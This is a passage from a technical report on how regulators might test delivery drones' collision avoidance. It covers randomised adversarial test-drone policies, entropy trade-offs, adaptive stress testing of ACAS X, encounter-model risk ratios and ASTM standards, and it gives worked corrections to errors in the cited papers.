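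### Counting the flights that remain

To find lost positions, Fremont and Seshia count the successful flights that the test drone can still produce no matter what its opponent does. This count, which they call the *width*, also determines how random a policy can be. A finished flight has a width of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. At any earlier position, the width is the sum of the next positions' widths if the test drone moves next, and the smallest of those widths if the opponent does.

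The calculation produces two widths. W(hard) counts flights that satisfy the hard constraint, and W(both) counts flights that satisfy the soft constraint as well. Suppose no flight may have a probability above *d*, and the soft constraint must hold with probability at least *p*. Fremont and Seshia prove that a suitable policy exists exactly when:

W(hard) ≥ 1/d and W(both) ≥ p/d

The first condition is the familiar one that a cap of *d* requires at least 1/*d* flights. The second applies the same reasoning to the flights that satisfy both constraints, whose probabilities must add up to at least *p*. Proving that the two conditions are sufficient is harder, and Fremont and Seshia do it by constructing a policy.

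Their construction is easiest to see in the counter game described earlier, where the first player must keep the counter between −2 and 2 (hard) and preferably finish at zero or above (soft). The widths at the start are 4 and 1, which are the sums of the widths after the three opening moves:

| Opening move | W(hard) after the move | W(both) after the move | Probability of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
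| Raise the counter | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Leave it alone | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lower it | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |

The last column is for a cap of 1/2 and a soft constraint that must hold at least half the time. The conditions are then 4 ≥ 2 and 1 ≥ 1, so a policy exists, though the second condition holds only with equality. With a cap of 1/3, the second condition would become 1 ≥ 1.5, so no policy would exist.

If the first player chose its opening in proportion to W(hard), all four games would be equally likely against the worst opponent, but only one of the four would end at zero or above. Fremont and Seshia therefore assign probability 1/2, the most the cap allows, to the one game that satisfies both constraints, and split the other half equally among the remaining three games, 1/6 each. Leaving the counter alone keeps two of those three games open, so the first player does this with probability 1/3.

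The opponent may be less obstructive than in the worst case. For example, if both players leave the counter at zero on their first turns, the first player can then produce three acceptable games, although the plan assumed only two. The method leaves out one game and chooses between the other two with equal probability. The policy must therefore store the planned number of games, because the counter's current value isn't enough to determine it. Fremont and Seshia also give a small game that no policy based only on the current position can solve.

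The computed policy guarantees the highest possible success rate for a given cap. It may still do worse than another policy against a particular opponent. No single policy can be best against every opponent, because the player sometimes has to commit to a move before it knows which kind of opponent it faces.

### The patrol drone

Fremont and Seshia applied this method to the surveillance drone described earlier, for which the smallest possible cap was 2.2 × 10⁻¹². The drone also had to have at least a 3/4 probability of visiting no target twice. By the second condition, it must therefore have at least 340 billion possible flights without a repeat visit against any opponent.

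They then tested the policy in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using the PX4 autopilot to convert each grid move into control actions. One simulated opponent moved towards the patrol drone whenever it could, and another flew a fixed loop. They ran the policy four times against each. The runs against the fixed loop show the randomness most clearly, because the patrol drone took different routes even though the opponent's route never changed.

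Eight runs are enough to check that an autopilot can follow the routes, but they provide little evidence about a distribution over hundreds of billions of flights. The guarantee about that distribution comes from the proof.

A smaller problem can leave much less variety. On a web page about this line of research, Fremont describes a demonstration in which a drone had to visit five locations, never the same one twice in a row, and recharge after at most three visits. In 80% of patrols, it had to visit each location exactly once. Even the most random policy produced at least one route with a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

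### Trading variety against success

As the previous section explained, wind and other chance events can satisfy a cap without the test drone varying its own behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore maximise causal entropy instead of counting flights. For a Markov decision process, in which the delivery drone's turns are random, they look for the policy that maximises:

entropy + λ × probability of success

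The number λ sets how much weight success gets relative to variety (it is unrelated to the λ in the limits on labels). At λ = 0, only variety matters. As λ grows, the test drone gives up more variety for a better chance of completing its task. The method has already deleted the moves that could lead to a violation of the hard constraint, so success here means satisfying the soft constraint.

To find the best policy, the method works backwards through these equations, where *s* is a situation, *a* is a move and *s′* is a situation that may follow:

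At the end of a run: V(s) = λ after a success, and 0 after a failure

Value of a move: Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Value of a situation: V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Probability of choosing a move: σ(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The second equation averages over chance events, and the third combines the values of all the available moves. The usual equations for planning under chance, called Bellman equations, would take only the largest of those values, so the policy would always select that move. The smoothed version used here adds value for having alternatives, so the policy selects moves at random, with better moves more likely.

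In a single decision between a move that succeeds and a move that fails, the first has a value of λ and the second has a value of 0, so the test drone chooses the successful move with probability exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + 1). To succeed with probability 0.8, it must be four times as likely to choose the successful move as the failing one, which requires λ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The resulting entropy is 0.50 nats, out of a possible 0.69. Nats are like bits but use natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Other values of λ give other combinations:

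| λ | Probability of success | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The policy has to be less varied when moves can fail by chance. Suppose the good move fails 2% of the time because the delivery drone turns back. To succeed in 80% of runs, the test drone now has to choose the good move 82% of the time. λ rises to 1.52, and the entropy falls to 0.48 nats.

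At λ = 0, the equations of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a policy that favours moves leaving more choices open later. They describe this policy as choosing equally among the available moves, which is true for a single decision but not in general. Suppose one opening move ends the run and the other leads to a second choice between two moves. Choosing equally each time gives 1.5 bits of entropy. The policy from the equations chooses the second opening move two-thirds of the time, which makes all three possible runs equally likely and gives 1.58 bits. The equations maximise entropy, but they also produce the bias seen in the patrolling robot that almost always entered the larger room.

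### Finding the right λ

Plotting the success rate and entropy for every λ gives a curve of the best possible trade-offs, called the *Pareto front*. A policy on this curve can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. As λ increases, success rises and entropy falls, so a program can find the required point by a simple search.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search in three stages. They first compute the two ends of the curve, where only variety or only success matters. They then double λ, starting from 1, until the entropy is at or below the required minimum. Finally, they repeatedly halve the interval between the last two values of λ.

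The four-house test fixes the success rate instead of the entropy, but the same search works. In the single decision above, the success rate is too low at λ = 1 and higher than required at λ = 2. Halving this interval four times places the right value between 1.375 and 1.4375. The policy at the upper end succeeds with probability 0.81 and has 0.49 nats of entropy, which is very close to the highest entropy possible at the required success rate.

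Each value of λ requires one pass over the model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that λ = 100 was usually enough to reach nearly the highest possible success rate. Trying λ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 takes eight passes, and at most 13 more would locate λ to within 0.01.

The search also shows when an agency's requirements cannot all be met. At λ = 1.39, entropy plus λ times the success rate can be at most 1.61. A success rate of 0.9 with 0.5 nats of entropy would total 1.75, so no policy can achieve both. The agency can discover this before any aircraft takes off and relax one of its requirements.

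An agency may also not know how many nats of entropy to require. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest stating each requirement as a share of its achievable range. In the single decision, success can range from 0.5 to 1 along the curve, and entropy from 0 to 0.69. A success rate of 0.8 is 60% of the way up its range and keeps 72% of the maximum entropy.

In theory, the search might never end if the required combination lies exactly on the curve. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat this as a technicality because a small change to the problem removes it. But an agency that asks for a success rate of 0.8 and as much unpredictability as possible is asking for a point exactly on the curve, so in practice it has to set a tolerance and stop the search once the result is within it.

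### Mixing two policies

The search can stop early if the agency is willing to mix two policies. Suppose the program has found one policy with a higher success rate than required and another with more variety than required. Before each run, the agency picks one of the two at random and uses it for the whole run. The success rate across runs is then the weighted average of the two policies' rates, and the entropy is at least the weighted average of their entropies. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use this argument to prove that if two combinations of success rate and entropy are achievable, so is every combination on the straight line between them.

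However, the paper's formula for the mixed policy, equation 12, averages the two policies' move probabilities separately in every situation. This amounts to choosing randomly between the policies again before each move, which can give a lower success rate than the proof guarantees.

Suppose the test drone has to make two choices in a row, each between a right move and a wrong one, and succeeds only if both are right. The policy for λ = 0 succeeds a quarter of the time, and the policy for very large λ always does. If the drone picks one of these policies at take-off with equal probability, its success rate is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. If it uses equation 12 with equal weights, each choice is right with probability 0.75, so its success rate is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If an agency required a success rate of 0.6, the policy from equation 12 would not meet it.

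The error doesn't affect the proof, because the proof uses a single draw. The error is also smaller when the two policies are nearly the same, as they are late in a fine search. But someone could easily copy it into software, and *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2021 work, repeats the equation unchanged.

An agency can fix the problem by drawing one policy at random and using it for every move. It can also average the policies at every move if it updates their weights according to how likely each policy was to have produced the moves so far. In the example, a correct first choice raises the weight of the more successful policy from 1/2 to 2/3. The second choice is then correct with probability 5/6, so the overall success rate is 0.75 × 5/6 = 0.625, the same as with a single draw.

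### When the delivery drone has choices too

In a stochastic game, the delivery drone also makes choices that have no probabilities in the model. A single λ for the whole run no longer works well, because the delivery drone can steer the test drone into situations where that λ produces plenty of variety but too little success.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues solve this with a technique they call *entropy matching*. The test drone first applies the smoothed equations on the assumption that the delivery drone will do whatever leaves it the least entropy. If the delivery drone does something else, the test drone has more entropy available than the guaranteed level. It then raises λ until its entropy falls back to that level, which improves its chance of success.

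Suppose the delivery drone can choose between two situations. In one, the test drone has one good move and one bad move. In the other, it has one good move and four bad ones:

| Moves available | λ | Probability of success | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One good, four bad | 1.39 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| One good, four bad | 3.47 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

If the test drone kept λ at 1.39, the delivery drone could cut the test drone's success rate to 0.5 by choosing the second situation. If the test drone instead raises λ to 3.47, it succeeds with probability 0.89 and still has the required 0.50 nats. It can therefore guarantee both 0.50 nats and a success rate of 0.8, whatever the delivery drone does.

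Whenever the delivery drone leaves more room for variety, the test drone uses it to complete more of its rounds, and its flights become no more varied than in the worst case. In the second situation, the test drone could instead keep its success rate at 0.8 and have an entropy of 0.78 nats. The agency would prefer this if it cares more about varied traffic than about the test drone's deliveries.

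The program computes these policies by working backward from the end of the run, finding the trade-off curve between success and entropy for every situation. When the delivery drone moves next, the program keeps only the combinations that the test drone can achieve whichever move the delivery drone makes. This step corresponds to taking the smallest width in the 2018 method. Storing the curves lets the test drone look up a new λ quickly during the run.

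The stored curves are approximate, and their errors can add up over a run. In the 2021 paper, the total error in the success rate is at most the error of one curve times the number of moves. An 18-step run has 36 moves, counting both drones, so each curve would need to be accurate to about 0.03 percentage points to know the success rate to within one point. If the curves are too rough to determine whether a policy exists, the program halves the permitted error and starts again.

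### What the experiments measured

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote a prototype in Python that produced policies for the four-house grids described earlier. The time it took grew roughly in line with the size of the model, which in turn grew roughly in line with the length of the run. The running times plotted in Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis go up to about six minutes.

These results measure how fast the policies are computed. They don't include the entropy of the policies or how often the drones met, so they can't show whether the policies would make good tests. Within the model, the policies meet their requirements by construction, but that doesn't show whether the delivery drone would face difficult traffic.

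The prototype was fairly fast because it compressed the model into a *binary decision diagram*, which stores a long series of yes-or-no questions as a graph and merges parts that lead to the same results. To fit chance events into this form, the thesis turns them into fair coin flips. For a turn with probability 1/50, six flips give a number from 0 to 63. The calculation ignores numbers of 50 or more, and the drone turns if the number is 0.

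A footnote in the 2021 paper illustrates the compression with an 8 × 8 grid and 18 steps, but its arithmetic is wrong. It estimates the size of the uncompressed model by multiplying three numbers:

- (8 × 8)² = 4,096 combinations of positions for the two drones
- 2 × 18 = 36 points in the run
- 2⁴ × 2 = 32 states of the record that tracks the task

The footnote gives the product as about 37,000, but the correct value is 4,718,592. The printed figure is close to 64 × 36 × 16 = 36,864, so someone may have left out one drone's position and the last factor of two. The thesis repeats the mistake.

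The correction strengthens the case for compression. The footnote describes the compressed model as a diagram of 505,100 nodes that represents a game graph of 6,861 nodes. With the correct number of states, the diagram is about nine times smaller than the uncompressed model, and the game graph is almost 700 times smaller. If the uncompressed model had only 37,000 states, the diagram would be almost 14 times larger than the model it was supposed to compress.

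Even 4.7 million is too high, because that count includes every cell on the grid as a possible position for the delivery drone. If the delivery drone stays on the 12-cell loop that joins the houses, the product falls to about 885,000. The game graph is still about 130 times smaller than that, but the diagram is more than half the size of the uncompressed model.

### How the work grows

How long the computation takes depends on how the agency writes its requirements. Fremont and Seshia use *finite automata*, simple machines that process a flight one move at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The 16 combinations of visited and unvisited houses could be the states of such a machine. For requirements in this form, computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which is usually manageable.

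The number of states can become a problem because it doubles with each extra yes-or-no record, such as whether a certain kind of encounter has happened.

The agency could write its requirements more compactly in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Fremont and Seshia show that computing a policy is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. Finding one predictable policy is already this hard, so the randomness constraint doesn't put the problem in a harder class.

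A finer grid is likely to add the most computation for a regulator, since 33-second steps are too long to capture an avoidance manoeuvre. If each step lasted five seconds and the drones still moved one cell per step, the cells would have to be 6.7 times narrower. The test drone would have 44 times as many possible positions, the delivery drone would have 6.7 times as many on its loop, and the run would have 6.7 times as many steps. The model would therefore be almost 2,000 times larger.

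If the compressed model grew by the same factor and the running time grew in proportion, a six-minute computation would take about eight days, or about 14 years with one-second steps. Better compression, faster software and parallel computing could reduce these times considerably, but a method tested on a 7 × 7 grid may not work on a realistic map.

### Later work on larger problems

*Approximate counting* is one way to handle larger problems. In *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, Gittis, Vin and Fremont describe a program that estimates the number of acceptable routes instead of counting them exactly. For the delivery robot with three charging stations, the program took between 20 and 24 minutes on a 6 × 6 map, while the exact method took over seven hours. The program also solved a 7 × 7 map that the exact method couldn't finish in 24 hours,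 but it didn't solve the 8 × 8 map.

The faster, approximate method has looser guarantees. The researchers wanted no route to have a probability above 0.001%, but this method could guarantee only that none exceeded 0.1% at its strictest setting or 10% at its loosest. It also took about 20 seconds to generate each route, compared with a millisecond or less for the exact method. That delay doesn't matter for a robot that chooses its whole route in advance, but a test drone has to respond to the delivery drone during the run. Even without the delay, the method wouldn't suit a test drone because it doesn't handle an opponent.

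Other researchers have removed the fixed time limit. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) shows that entropy may then have no upper bound. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) avoids this problem by maximising the long-run average entropy per step, while requiring the robot to complete its task with probability 1. This approach might suit a test drone that flew all day, but neither paper includes an opponent, so the world model would have to treat the delivery drone's behaviour as random.

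Extending the method to continuous flight appears to be an open problem. Fremont and Seshia listed it as future work in 2018, and none of the theory papers on Fremont's page, the latest from 2022, addresses it. A basic difficulty is that a continuous path has infinitely many variations, so a policy can give every exact path a probability of zero. The policy would then satisfy any cap, even if all its flights looked almost the same.

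For now, an agency would have to compute the route on a grid and let an autopilot fly it, as Fremont and Seshia did in their simulator test. The guarantees would apply only to the sequence of cells, so the agency would need separate evidence that the drones stay safely apart as they move between cells.

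## When is it better to search for failures than to vary at random?

An agency that wants to know how a delivery drone can fail will usually learn this faster from a search than from random flights. To estimate how often the drone fails, it needs encounters chosen with known odds. The randomised test drone is better suited to the second task, because its policy gives every move a known probability, although these aren't the odds of real traffic. The main alternatives choose encounters for other purposes:

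| Method | What it aims for | What the tester needs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised test drone | The most varied flights that avoid collisions and cover the houses | A world model that includes the delivery drone | The drone coped with a sample of varied traffic |
| Adaptive stress testing | The likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure | A simulator that runs the drone's software, and the odds of each disturbance | The search found no failure in the time it had |
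| Simulation on an encounter model | An estimate of how much the avoidance system reduces risk | A simulator and a statistical model of traffic | The system removes at least a stated share of the risk |
| Test computed from a specification | A situation that exposes a chosen fault | Exact rules for the drone and a list of faults | The drone has none of the listed faults, if the test ran long enough |
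| Restricted surroundings | A situation in which the drone must show a chosen behaviour | A map of the drone's possible moves | The drone showed the behaviour and finished its job |

### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any aircraft will crash in a simulator if the tester is allowed to arrange sufficiently bad luck. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a failure. They treat everything that the system under test doesn't control as a disturbance, including the wind and the moves of other aircraft. A program picks the disturbances one step at a time and receives a score:

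- For each disturbance, it receives log *p*, where *p* is the probability of that disturbance (or the probability density, if the disturbance can vary continuously).
- If the encounter ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward.
- If the encounter ends safely, it loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest score, provided the reward for failure is large enough. Suppose one collision requires a gust with probability 1/10 and a late turn with probability 1/50. Their combined probability is 1/500, and their natural logarithms add up to −6.2. A collision that requires four such gusts has a probability of 1/10,000 and a total of −9.2, so the first collision scores higher. The penalty for distance guides the program towards a failure before it has found one.

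The search program learns by trial and error, always starting from the same situation. It favours early disturbances that have scored well, sometimes tries new ones, and fills in the rest of the encounter at random. It controls the disturbances only through the simulator's random number generator, so it doesn't need access to the software's internal workings. Lee and colleagues tested a compiled program that the FAA had given them. A drone manufacturer could likewise supply its avoidance software without revealing the source code.

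They tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the intended replacement for TCAS. With 2,000 attempts at each of 100 two-aircraft starting situations, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the situations. With three aircraft and 1,000 attempts per situation, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Plain random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time as the search.

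The 18% is not a failure rate, because the program made up to 2,000 attempts to cause each failure, and Lee and colleagues chose starting situations that were likely to lead to one. For the other 82 situations, it is hard to tell whether no near miss was possible or the search failed to find one. The comparison also ran on a laptop, which makes random simulation look weaker than it is. Lee and colleagues cite much larger random studies, with up to 75 million encounters, that did produce near misses.

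In several of the failures, the two aircraft swapped heights during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot then followed outdated advice. With three aircraft, each could receive contradictory messages from the other two. The software then told all three to follow the same climb rate, which did nothing to separate them. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

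The most likely single failure may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose a delivery drone can fail through one sequence of events with probability 1/500, or through any of 1,000 similar sequences with probability 1/10,000 each. The search will rank the first sequence highest, but the others together cause 50 times as many failures. An agency should therefore collect many failures and group them by cause before deciding which matter most.

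### Failures that no drone could avoid

A search can also find encounters that no aircraft could have escaped. In some of the near misses that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other, leaving the software too little time and space to prevent the near miss. In another, an aircraft was trapped between one below and one closing from above, and it was unclear whether it had any satisfactory way out. A third began with the aircraft in positions they might never reach in practice.

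The design of ACAS X accounts for situations in which no manoeuvre would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues explain that its developers compute its advice by working backwards from a collision, much like the calculation behind the test drone's policy. In their example, the computed table recommends no manoeuvre just before some collisions, because neither climbing nor descending would help.

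It would be unfair to fail a delivery drone for an encounter in which it could not have avoided a collision. An agency can rule out some of these encounters by limiting the other aircraft's speed and rate of turn, but even a slow aircraft can turn into the drone's path too late for the drone to respond.

Another remedy is to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran two simulations with the same random numbers but different avoidance software, and rewarded the search program for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. If the other system avoids the near miss, the failure wasn't inevitable. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near misses with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. A new delivery drone may have no comparable system, but its manufacturer could compare the old and new versions of its software to check whether an update had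 introduced faults.

An agency could also apply the backward calculation to the delivery drone. It would show whether any sequence of moves could have brought the drone to safety from the moment it could first have detected the other aircraft. If none could, the agency shouldn't count the encounter as an avoidance failure. It should still keep the result, because a drone that can't escape a common kind of encounter may need better sensors or airspace with less traffic.

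The randomised test drone has the opposite problem, since its caution can rule out difficult encounters that a good delivery drone could handle.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Encounter models let a tester estimate how well an avoidance system works in realistic traffic. Those that Katz and colleagues describe often have two parts. The first gives the probability of each starting arrangement and accounts for links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The second gives the probability of each change in speed, direction or height during the encounter. A program draws many encounters from the model and counts the near misses.

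The *risk ratio* compares the results with and without the avoidance system:

Risk ratio = P(near miss in an encounter, with the system) / P(near miss in an encounter, without it)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in near misses when the drone has no avoidance system. With the system, 30 of those encounters still do, and the drone's manoeuvres cause six new near misses. The risk ratio is 36/200 = 0.18. The estimated risk ratios given earlier for TCAS are about 0.125 when one aircraft has it and 0.016 when both do.

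ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023) limited this ratio for small drones that meet crewed aircraft to 0.18 if the other aircraft broadcast its position through ADS-B and 0.30 if it did not. To stop systems from acting only at the last moment, the standard also required them to reduce how often the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of each other. The limits for that ratio were 0.40 with ADS-B and 0.50 without it.

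A low risk ratio doesn't make collisions rare if encounters are frequent. The 2025 edition of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* assumes that a drone will meet smaller crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. If a delivery drone met other aircraft ten times a day, the same ratio would allow 40 times as many near misses, other things being equal.

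The ratio also leaves out equipment failures. The 2023 edition of F3442 covered these separately, requiring the system to lose its function less than once per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than once per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace. Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that people who simulate large sets of encounters have also given too little attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots.

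The choice of encounters can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues reproduce comparisons of ACAS X and TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounters in the set | Near misses per 10,000 with TCAS | Near misses per 10,000 with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 6 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X did better on all three, by margins that ranged from modest to large. The 2023 edition of F3442 therefore required encounters that represented the traffic where the drone would fly, and based the drone's operating limits on the limits of those encounters.

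### Drones that meet other drones

Neither edition of F3442 sets a limit for encounters between two drones. The 2025 edition defines a measure for them but leaves the limits to later work. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) also excludes these encounters. A delivery drone could therefore meet F3442 without anyone testing it against another drone, as the four-house test is meant to do.

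A limit would also need a near-miss distance that suits small drones. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues) derives one from the risk of collision when neither aircraft takes avoiding action.

Avoidance systems for these encounters already exist. MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with the FAA and others to develop ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones. It can advise a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend, since small drones often can't change height as quickly as an airliner. According to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, it avoids larger aircraft and other small drones, and accounts for obstacles and terrain. The 2023 edition of F3442 named it as a reference design. Mosaic ATM and its partners spent a year on a prototype for the FAA that handles only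 encounters between small drones, using the drones' Remote ID broadcasts.

To calculate a collision risk ratio, the agency needs encounters in which the other aircraft doesn't always give way. Many encounter models provide these by sampling the two flight paths independently. Flights against a test drone with a hard ban on collisions can't be used, because there would be no collisions with or without the delivery drone's avoidance system, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

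Assuming this independence would be wrong for two delivery drones whose operators share their flight plans, because planning makes some encounters less likely. The assumption may be reasonable if the agency is testing what happens when planning fails.

Even with good models, the agency has to choose a limit. One possible benchmark is how well two human pilots avoid each other by sight, which Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) simulated in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*. In their simulation, either pilot could spot the other and react, and a pilot who saw an aircraft knew its exact position and speed. That last assumption overstates human ability, so it makes the benchmark harder for drones to meet. ASTM lists the study among the research to consider in its planned revision of F3442, which may change the limits. Encounters between two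 drones involve no pilots on board, so the limit for them will need some other justification.

### Tests that force a fault to appear

Sometimes the tester already knows which fault to look for. In *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018) compute tests that reveal certain simple faults in every system built to the same rules. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two lights must never be green together. A car waiting on the farm road must eventually get a green light, and if no car is waiting, the highway must eventually get one. A camera must photograph any car that races off as soon as the farm-road light turns green.

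Suppose the camera never takes a picture. A random test would reveal this only if a car happened to leave at exactly the right moment. The computed test makes it happen:

1. Keep the farm road empty until the highway light turns green.
2. Put a car on the farm road and wait for its light to turn green.
3. Remove the car immediately. The controller must now take a picture.

The rules don't specify how long the controller may take to change the lights, so the test waits and responds to what the controller does. If the farm-road light never turns green, the controller has broken another rule. Bloem and colleagues compute the test as a strategy in a game against the system, much as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compute the test drone's policy for a game against the delivery drone.

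A drone version might start from the rule that the delivery drone must turn right when it meets another aircraft head-on. The test drone would wait until the delivery drone was on a straight stretch between two houses and then approach from the other end. If the rules allowed the delivery drone to wait at a house forever, no strategy could guarantee that the two drones would meet.

The guarantee covers only the faults on the tester's list. Bloem and colleagues argue that the tests are useful beyond that list because most programs are nearly correct, and tests that catch simple faults also tend to catch more complex ones. A fault may appear only after some earlier event, so they compute several strategies for the same fault. They also identify choices that a tester could make at random without affecting the guarantee. So an agency could force a head-on encounter while varying how the test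 drone reaches it.

A case study on a safety-critical part of a satellite compared computed tests with random ones. Adding the computed tests exercised more of the code and caught more deliberately planted faults. Some behaviour appeared only after complicated sequences of inputs that random testing was unlikely to produce.

In *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, Badithela and Murray (2021) restrict the system's surroundings instead. They cite a 2007 contest for self-driving cars where the organisers placed barriers and parked cars so that a car had to reverse and pull in repeatedly to park. Their algorithm blocks certain moves so that the system can reach its goal only by passing through chosen places in order. It keeps as many separate routes open as it can, so the system still has some choice. On a small grid, blocking four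 moves was enough to make the system visit two marked cells on the way to its goal.

In the four-house test, the agency could close one side of the loop so that the delivery drone had to use the other, where it might meet the test drone. But fixed barriers can't ensure that both drones arrive there at the same time. A test drone that responds to the delivery drone could time its arrival to match. Badithela and Murray also give a layout in which no fixed barriers would work, and in 2021 they left for future work the case where the surroundings react during the test.

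### What the drone-testing contests show

The contest in which entrants place boxes as obstacles around a simulated drone's route offers recent evidence on how well searches work. It tests PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that uses cameras to avoid obstacles. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* reports that the boxes must fit within an area of 70 by 40 metres, and that 58 of the 60 tests produced by the paper's own method brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

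The 97% figure leaves out any simulations that the method used to find those tests, so it isn't the share of all its simulations that ended in failure. The omission matters because a single detailed simulation can take several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry that draws obstacle layouts at random from a chosen range and screens them with a simulator about ten times faster. The faster simulator uses the same route planner as the detailed one and predicts how close the drone will come to the obstacles. If a detailed simulation takes five minutes, a computer can run 288 in a day, or screen about 2,880 layouts with the faster simulator. The entry combines random variation with a search, because it generates layouts at random and then judges them by their predicted danger.

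The contest can also reward failures from which we learn little about the drone. If the only way through is a gap less than three metres wide, the drone has to come within 1.5 metres of one side, however well it flies. Because the boxes don't move, success in the contest also doesn't show that a method would find good encounters with another aircraft.

### Search in simulation, vary at random in flight

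An agency should search for failures in simulation, mainly because a search can take so many attempts. The two-aircraft search by Lee and colleagues allowed up to 200,000 encounters of about 50 seconds each. With real aircraft, that would take almost four months of continuous flying, and some of the encounters would end in near misses or collisions.

The agency should also use random variation in simulation, where it can run many more encounters than in real flights. If a fault appears in one encounter in 10,000, 100 random flights have a 1% chance of revealing it, while 100,000 random simulations are almost certain to. A targeted search is most useful for faults too rare to find even with that many random simulations.

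The campaign could begin with a few real flights to check the simulator, using aircraft on safely offset paths. ASTM's testing guide takes a similar approach, using flight tests to check the models and then simulations to provide much of the evidence for the risk ratio. The manufacturer would search for failures, discard those that no drone could have avoided, and fix the rest. It would then search again for encounters where the new software fails but the old software did not.

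Once the manufacturer has stopped changing the software, an independent tester could estimate the risk ratio by simulating encounters drawn from an encounter model. The tester should draw new encounters, because the manufacturer will already have fixed the faults that its own search found. If the tester simulates dangerous encounters more often than they would occur, they have to reweight the results to correct for this.

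The agency could then recreate some of the worst simulated encounters by flying the real delivery drone against a virtual aircraft. These flights would show whether the drone responds as the simulator predicted. Because the agency chose them for their difficulty, it should report their results separately from those of the random flights.

The randomised test drone would fly last, for a number of runs fixed in advance. The search may have revealed an important kind of encounter that the agency hadn't thought of, such as another aircraft approaching just as the delivery drone leaves a house. The agency can reserve a minimum share of the runs for that encounter, provided it does so before the first run. If the delivery drone then fails in a way that the simulator can't reproduce, the simulator needs correcting and the earlier searches then need repeating.

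## What do passed tests show about the delivery drone?

If the delivery drone passes every run, the agency can put an upper limit on how often it would fail in further runs of the same kind. With 300 independent runs, the limit is about one failure in 100, and with 3,000 it is about one in 1,000. To draw any conclusion about ordinary service, the agency also has to know how service traffic differs from the test drone. The ban on collisions keeps some of that traffic out of the tests.

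### The limit from a perfect record

Let *q* be the probability that the delivery drone fails a run. If *q* is the same every time and the runs are independent, the drone passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *q* at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen runs, this is very close to 3/*n*:

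| Runs, all passed | Flying time at ten minutes a run | 95% limit on the failure probability per run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 hours | 17% |
| 300 | 50 hours | 1.0% |
| 900 | 150 hours | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 0.10% |

The 95% means that a drone worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. It is not the probability that the drone is better than the limit.

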